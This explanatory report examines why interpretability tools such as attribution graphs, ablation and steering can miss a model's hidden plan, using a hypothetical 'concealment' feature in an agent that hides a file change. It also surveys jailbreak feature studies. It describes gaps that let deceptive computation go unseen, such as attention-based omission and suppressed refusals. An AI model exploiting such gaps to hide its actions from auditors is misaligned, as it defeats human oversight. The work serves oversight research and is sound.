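Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, but a feature can contribute without being necessary. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, argues that ablation understates what features do. Other features may sustain the behaviour, as the backup features for refusal do. The model also reads the same information at several tokens, so it may recover from one token what the researcher removed at another.

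*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example from Llama-2-7B-chat. Of 30 adversarial prompts, four got past the model's refusals. For each of the four, the researchers set to zero the three features whose activity had risen most compared with a matched harmless prompt. None of the four answers turned into a refusal.

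Wagle and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, with the attack's effect spread over many features. That is plausible, since the three features accounted for only about 15 per cent of the activity that emerged under attack. But the researchers chose them for how strongly they fired, not for their effect on the output, and the graphs covered only the model's earlier layers. The features may therefore have been the wrong ones, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

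*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme failure, in which removing essentially all of the most active transcoder features left the output unchanged on some prompts. The paper attributes this at least partly to information in the error term, which remains when features are ablated.

If lowering a concealment feature has no effect, the researcher can lower a whole group of similar features at every token where they fire. The researcher can also raise the feature, because the added signal can change the behaviour even when other features carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* steers in both directions for this reason. If a moderate increase changes the behaviour but ablation does not, it is more likely that ablation failed because of redundancy. The increase does not show how much the feature contributed at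 its original level.

### When steering creates the effect

When ablating a feature has only a weak effect, researchers often steer more strongly. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activity before the output changed much. They also often activated inactive features at levels well above those features' typical activity. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

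Negative steering gives a transcoder feature a value the model never produces, since these features are always either inactive or positive. It can therefore do more than remove the feature's effect. *Many Are My Names* found that steering features for narrative writing negatively could bring out the assistant persona. Similarly, steering a concealment feature strongly negative might make a model unusually candid, even if the feature's ordinary activity had not been suppressing candor.

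Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments multiply features by up to 15. They also show that an intervention can create unnatural activity even when every value comes from a natural example. Suppose a model's activity for some category always falls within a circle of radius r. If a researcher combines the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point, the resulting point is √2 × r, or about 1.4r, from the centre, which is outside the circle.

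Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, cause such departures from natural activity. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways the model does not use on real text, which can produce the output the researcher predicted.

To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention activated them. Liu and Chen then checked which of the interventions that had produced the expected answer depended on a planted pathway.

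On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to the model's natural activity by two standard distance measures, although one might expect them to be the furthest from it.

A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen held the later neurons within the ranges they reach on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test identified a planted pathway with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Scores in the three larger models fell to 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

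In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but there the researchers had excluded the genuine direction, so the method had to find another that worked. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary tests, though the check can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its range.

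The safest first test sets a flagged feature to strengths it reaches on real text. If a concealment feature produces a forbidden tool call only at ten times its highest natural activity, the test shows that the model can be pushed into that action, but it is weak evidence that the feature was causing the action before the change.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. This biases the test in favour of the hypothesis, because the largest of many results can be large by chance. If each of 20 layer ranges had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing effect by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring layers usually give similar results, but also choosing among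 strengths and feature groups would raise it.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* shows how the choice of steering strength and baseline can affect a conclusion. At a strength of 4, the effect of steering in each direction looked statistically significant on its own, but neither remained significant after the study corrected for multiple comparisons. At a strength of 8, both effects passed the corrected test against random steering, but only one passed it against no steering.

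Searching for an effective intervention can also favour the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen trained a method to find directions that changed the model's answer on the pronoun task. When planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Trying a few layers by hand is a much weaker search, but it also selects for a change in the output, regardless of the mechanism.

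To avoid this, the researcher can choose the layers and strength on one set of prompts, then keep those settings fixed when testing the feature on new prompts. The random features should be tuned the same way, so if the researcher tests the concealment feature at its best layer, each random feature should also be tested at its own best layer.

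## What the graphs leave out and how much a reassuring graph is worth

Interventions can test the routes a graph shows, but a researcher has little reason to test a route that is missing from it. Suppose the graph for a dubious request shows a "concealment" feature feeding refusal features and nothing else. The feature may have no other role on that prompt, or it may also feed a plan that the graph leaves out. The more often graphs miss such routes, the less this one should reassure the researcher.

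### How much the 2025 graphs covered

The best-known coverage figures date from March 2025 and describe two models. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50 per cent next-token agreement for their 18-layer model only on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered the figure. Because they also excluded the original model's mistakes, the figure does not show how well the replacement model copies those mistakes.

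Reconstruction error is the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. It was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million. The missing part could be a little of every computation or the whole of a few rare ones, so the Haiku figure does not mean that the features explain 78.3 per cent of what Haiku does.

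Error nodes fill this gap in a local replacement model, so two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on them. The backward walk behind the influence scores ends when it reaches a node with no inputs, which must be a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token embedding. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

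In an invented example, an output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node. The feature gets 75 per cent of its own input from the prompt and the rest from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the non-error shares of the two nodes' inputs, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78.

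Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for a representative prompt, using 10 million features of each kind.

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The per-layer graph is almost as complete as the cross-layer one, but it traces much less of the output back to the prompt, probably because its routes are longer and have more chances to hit an error node. On another prompt, the average route had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. If the completeness score is roughly the chance that a step avoids an error node, the chance that a whole route avoids them is about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer graph and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer graph. Both results are close to the replacement scores, but this is only a rough check because the route lengths come from a different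 prompt.

By the same reasoning, a graph is more likely to have a gap in a plan that runs through many features than in a short route from a recognised danger to the "I" that opens a refusal. The risk is greater in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, for which circuit-tracer lists only per-layer transcoders.

Shorter routes can also misrepresent the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other in turn. The cross-layer graph could not show this loop, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model uses it.

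Lindsey and colleagues call their success rate hard to quantify, but they report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Haiku examples therefore show what a graph can reveal, but they can't be used to estimate how often graphs fail.

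These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A researcher with a newer dictionary can calculate completeness and replacement for the graph being studied, which is more informative than an old average. But a high score applies only to the traced token, so a graph traced from "I" can have a completeness of 0.95 and still leave out a tool call that the model nearly made.

### When the missing part is an error node

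Gaps in a graph, such as error nodes, can hide a route into refusal and make a safeguard look inactive, or hide a route into an action and make a plan look harmless.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of the first. They asked Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, with the key words scrambled and oddly capitalised, and Haiku refused. In the graph, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input. They were not surprised, because the transcoder's training data contained little text like this. If a concealment feature had helped the model recognise the scrambled words, its effect on the refusal could have passed through those error nodes. It would then have looked like a feature that fires only because the subject came up.

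The second mistake seems more likely in agent sessions. Plainly worded harmful requests are common in the conversations that companies use to train refusals, and a dictionary trained on similar text should cover them well. An agent's plan to hide a change to a particular file is rarer, so more of it may end up in error nodes. The graph would then show the feature's support for refusal but leave out its support for the plan.

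Even a small missing influence can cancel a result. In the invented example with features S, H and P, S appeared to suppress the tool call slightly, but an eighth of the error feeding that tool call would cancel that effect.

An error node can hide a flagged feature's influence only if it depends on the feature, which rules out errors in earlier layers or at earlier tokens. To check the rest, a researcher can lower the feature in the real model and measure how much the errors change. If the errors that feed the tool call change a lot, some of the feature's influence probably passes through them, and the graph should not count as reassuring. If they hardly change, they matter less for this feature, however large they are.

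### When attention does the work

The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one word rather than another, because the method freezes attention patterns. Given a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and then a second mention of "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

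This gap is a particular problem for a concealment feature, because a model can leave out an awkward fact by not attending to the place where it appears. A feature that turned attention away from that place would have no edge for that effect, and the graph could show only the feature's harmless routes. The same gap can hide a safeguard, as it would with Haiku's "refuse and redirect" feature, which acts by reducing attention to the correct answer. But false reassurance is the greater danger here, because omission is such a natural form of concealment.

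Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offer a partial remedy. An attention head (one of several units that move information in each attention layer) compares the position doing the looking, called the query, with each position it could look at, called a key. The result is a score for each key. Because the score is a product of the activity at the two positions, the researchers can write it as a sum over pairs of features:

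score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) × aⱼ(k) × w(i, j) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ(q) is the activity of feature i at the query, aⱼ(k) is the activity of feature j at the key, and w(i, j) is how strongly the head responds to that pair. If a "concealment" feature has activity 2 at the query, an "awkward fact" feature has activity 3 at the key, and w(i, j) is −0.5, the pair lowers the score by 3. The researchers also record how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

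In the question about the war, the heads that carried the answer tended to attend to correct answers in general, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering a "correct answer" feature on option B and raising it on the other options. In the Aunt Sally example, removing features for the name of an aunt or uncle from what the heads responded to made Haiku predict generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

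That second test required changing 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head compensates. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. An auditor who cuts one attention route from a concealment feature may therefore see no change in the output, even if the route normally affects it.

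The method explains individual scores, but a head divides its attention according to how the scores compare. Suppose a head gives a harmless sentence a score of 3 and an awkward fact a score of 2. The harmless sentence then gets 73 per cent of the head's attention. If a concealment feature lowers the awkward fact's score to 0, that share rises to 95 per cent, even though the harmless sentence's score is still 3. To find the cause, a researcher has to look at the position of the awkward fact, which now gets little attention. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores there, but they have no automatic way to pick out the suppression that matters.

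Tracing attention also made the edges through the MLPs less reliable. The number of paths through chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, the researchers replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one layer of attention. With this design, the edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. Two other designs produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

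*Tracing Feature Circuits*, a more recent attempt by the forum author nuppal (2026), replaces all of GPT-2's attention and MLP computation with transcoders. One kind reproduces where each attention head attends, another reproduces the information that head moves, and a third reproduces the MLPs. Only about 10 to 20 query or key features are active on each token, which would make attention easier to read. But GPT-2 is old and small, and replacing more parts gives errors more places to build up.

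### Refusals that never started

A model can also comply with a dubious request because something switched off its refusal features. Suppose a refusal feature fires only if its total input is at least 3. It receives +5 from features that detect harm and −3 from a concealment feature, so its total input is 2 and it stays inactive. Without the concealment feature, its input would have been 5 and it would have fired. A standard graph leaves out inactive features, so it omits both the refusal feature and the −3 edge into it.

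This tends to make the graph too reassuring, because a feature that disables a safeguard appears to have no role in it. Like TWERA, a graph can also miss a safeguard when a concealment feature keeps a tool-call feature switched off.

Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it. Without a suspect, finding one is harder because the dictionary contains tens of millions of features. One of their suggestions is to ablate active features and look for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from firing. Doing this for the whole graph could take a great many runs, but a researcher with a single flagged feature needs only one ablation per prompt and can then list every feature that switches on. Refusal features on that list would be evidence against the flagged feature, while features for the forbidden action would be evidence in its favour.

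### What the dictionary never learned

A dictionary can contain features only for things that appeared often enough in its training text. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. A graph built with such a dictionary may have no refusal feature for a concealment feature to connect to. A concealment feature that helps produce refusals could then appear to have no effect, or even look like part of the plan if the dictionary did have features for the planned action.

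The effect is not total, since the experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B found usable refusal features in dictionaries trained on the base models. Still, before interpreting a missing refusal route, a researcher should check that the dictionary shows one when the model refuses a plainly harmful request.

Graphs can miss plans in the same way, which may be why Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in only about half of their poems. Researchers can expect a plan when a poem rhymes, but they usually have no comparable clue that a graph should contain a plan to deceive.

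Larger dictionaries help with coverage, but their features also tend to be more specific. This can lead to feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the cases the general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A general concealment feature might likewise be inactive when an agent hides a change to a file, because a narrower feature activates instead. A researcher tracking the general feature would then see a clean graph even though the narrower feature was active.

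Even a feature that the graph includes may have a misleading label. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, but it was only for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they had tested the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every kind of refusal, and the researchers expect labels for its many gradations to be worse.

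### Explaining good behaviour but not the lapses

Misbehaviour is usually rare in a model trained to behave well, so a method could describe the model accurately on most prompts and still fail on the few that worry an auditor. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested for a similar failure in circuits made of attention heads or connections between model components. For each circuit, they kept its parts working, replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages or other stand-in values, and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same.

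In their main task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it should complete the sentence with the other name. With averages as the stand-in values, one circuit found by hand and three found by automated methods agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuit found by hand scored 0.956 on a standard measure of how faithfully a circuit preserves the model's performance, where 1 is full recovery, yet it reproduced just 15.2 per cent of the model's errors.

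Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing computation. They searched for attention heads that would reproduce the model's errors when added back to the circuit, then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of these wrong. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of those errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, a restored head changed which name the later heads copied. The original circuit therefore explained well how GPT-2 usually succeeds, but it lacked components that determine when it fails.

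The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits preserve them less well than correct answers. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4 per cent of the examples that the researchers used to find a circuit, yet a small circuit preserved 80.3 per cent of the model's correct choices and only 54.4 per cent of its errors. Some of the difference comes from questions where two options are nearly tied, because a small inaccuracy is then enough to flip the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close to a tie, several gaps shrank. In one test on a code documentation task, a circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

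An attribution graph differs from these circuits because its error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model produces the same token as the original model, whether that token is right or wrong. But the cause of a wrong token can still be in the error nodes or in the part of the graph that pruning removes. Graphs from nine sessions in which an agent refused to hide a change are therefore weak evidence about a tenth session in which it hid one. The researcher needs to trace the tenth session itself, and should check how much of that graph comes from error nodes.

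### Taking apart the parameters

Even a transcoder that matched the MLPs' outputs perfectly on its training text could compute them differently and give wrong outputs on unfamiliar prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits up the model's own parameters, the numbers it learned in training, instead of using a copy of the MLPs.

They write each of the model's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

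W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. Training favours having only a few pieces be necessary on any given input. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed, even if an opposing algorithm selects the most damaging combination.

Without this last requirement, the method could reproduce every output perfectly by making a separate piece for each training example and using it only for that example. The pieces would amount to a lookup table and would not explain how the model works.

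The same method also applies to attention layers, since they have weight matrices too, and it found pieces that work across several attention heads. The pieces also showed less splitting into overly specific features than transcoders do. Both results are relevant to gaps that could hide a concealment feature's role.

So far, however, Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method's guarantee is also weak. They searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would damage the model's output, and measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the output probabilities don't change. The divergence was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. A piece that the method treats as irrelevant to an action can therefore still matter in some combination, and an auditor wants to rule that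 out.

Bushnaq and colleagues also distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph. An attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input. A computational graph would specify how each part responds to its inputs, in enough detail to calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their own graphs incomplete explanations because they are attribution graphs.

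Even in a graph with no error nodes, an edge of +2 from a concealment feature to a refusal feature does not show what would happen if the concealment feature fired twice as strongly. Gradients can also underestimate a feature's influence. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in a feature hardly affects where the head attends, but removing the feature might send the attention elsewhere.

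### Going back to neurons

A graph built from the model's own neurons would not need a dictionary, so there would be no MLP reconstruction error and no risk that the dictionary's training text had left out refusals. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures when the team ignored weakly active neurons to keep the numbers manageable.

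Two recent papers challenge this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they fire.

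*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" when it fires on a question about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and on another about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions look like an arbitrary mixture, and an automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

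They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts involved many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If concealment works similarly, an auditor would have to follow a group of neurons, but might be able to interpret each one.

Early results for safety work are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, partly through comparison with the same neurons in the base model. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

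Cammarata makes the broadest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for arbitrary mixing and that most neurons are understandable, even in very large models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this can guarantee a complete picture. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

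Nanda's objection applies to a flagged feature because the feature's role depends on what it combines with. Using neurons would still require tracing routes, and it would leave attention unexplained. A readable graph would also have to omit many weakly active neurons, so some of what is now in error nodes would instead be in neurons that the researcher never examined.

### The value of a clean graph

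A researcher can use simple probability to work out how much a clean graph should change their mind, though the inputs are hard to know. To take invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 flagged features serve a bad aim. Suppose also that the graph shows only routes into refusal for 60 per cent of the harmless features and, because it is incomplete, for 40 per cent of the bad ones.

That gives 540 clean graphs from harmless features and 40 from bad ones, so a clean graph lowers the probability that a feature serves a bad aim only from 10 per cent to 6.9 per cent (40 of 580). If better coverage reduced the share of bad features with clean graphs from 40 to 10 per cent, 10 of the 550 features with clean graphs would be bad, or 1.8 per cent.

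| Harmless features with a clean graph | Bad features with a clean graph | Chance of a bad aim after a clean graph |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% |

The last row shows what could happen if the dictionary had too few refusal features. Some harmless features would lose their visible routes into refusal, and a clean graph would become equally likely in both groups. It would then provide no evidence, even though no more plans would go undetected than in the first row. A graph made up mostly of error nodes should be similarly uninformative. Unless there is reason to think such graphs are more common for one group, the probability should stay at 10 per cent.

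Repeating the test helps only if the failures are independent. With the numbers in the first row, two independent clean graphs would lower the probability to 4.7 per cent. But if the dictionary has no feature for a certain kind of plan, every graph built with it will miss such plans, and ten clean graphs may be worth little more than one. A second graph built with a different dictionary, or one that includes attention, would be more informative than another from the same tool.

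Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whole models. Writing about the tools of 2025, they say that finding no problem would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that their methods missed one. A fall from 10 to 6.9 per cent is also very modest, and it concerns a single feature. The model may have other features that nobody has flagged.

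Researchers most need to measure what share of bad features have clean graphs. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter is the share of prompts on which the researchers learned something satisfying, so it doesn't show how many plans they found or missed. A laboratory could estimate the share by planting aims in some test models, giving graphs from all the models to researchers who don't know which ones have planted aims, and counting how often they judge a graph clean when the model has one. The estimate would be too low if planted aims are easier to trace than those that arise naturally.
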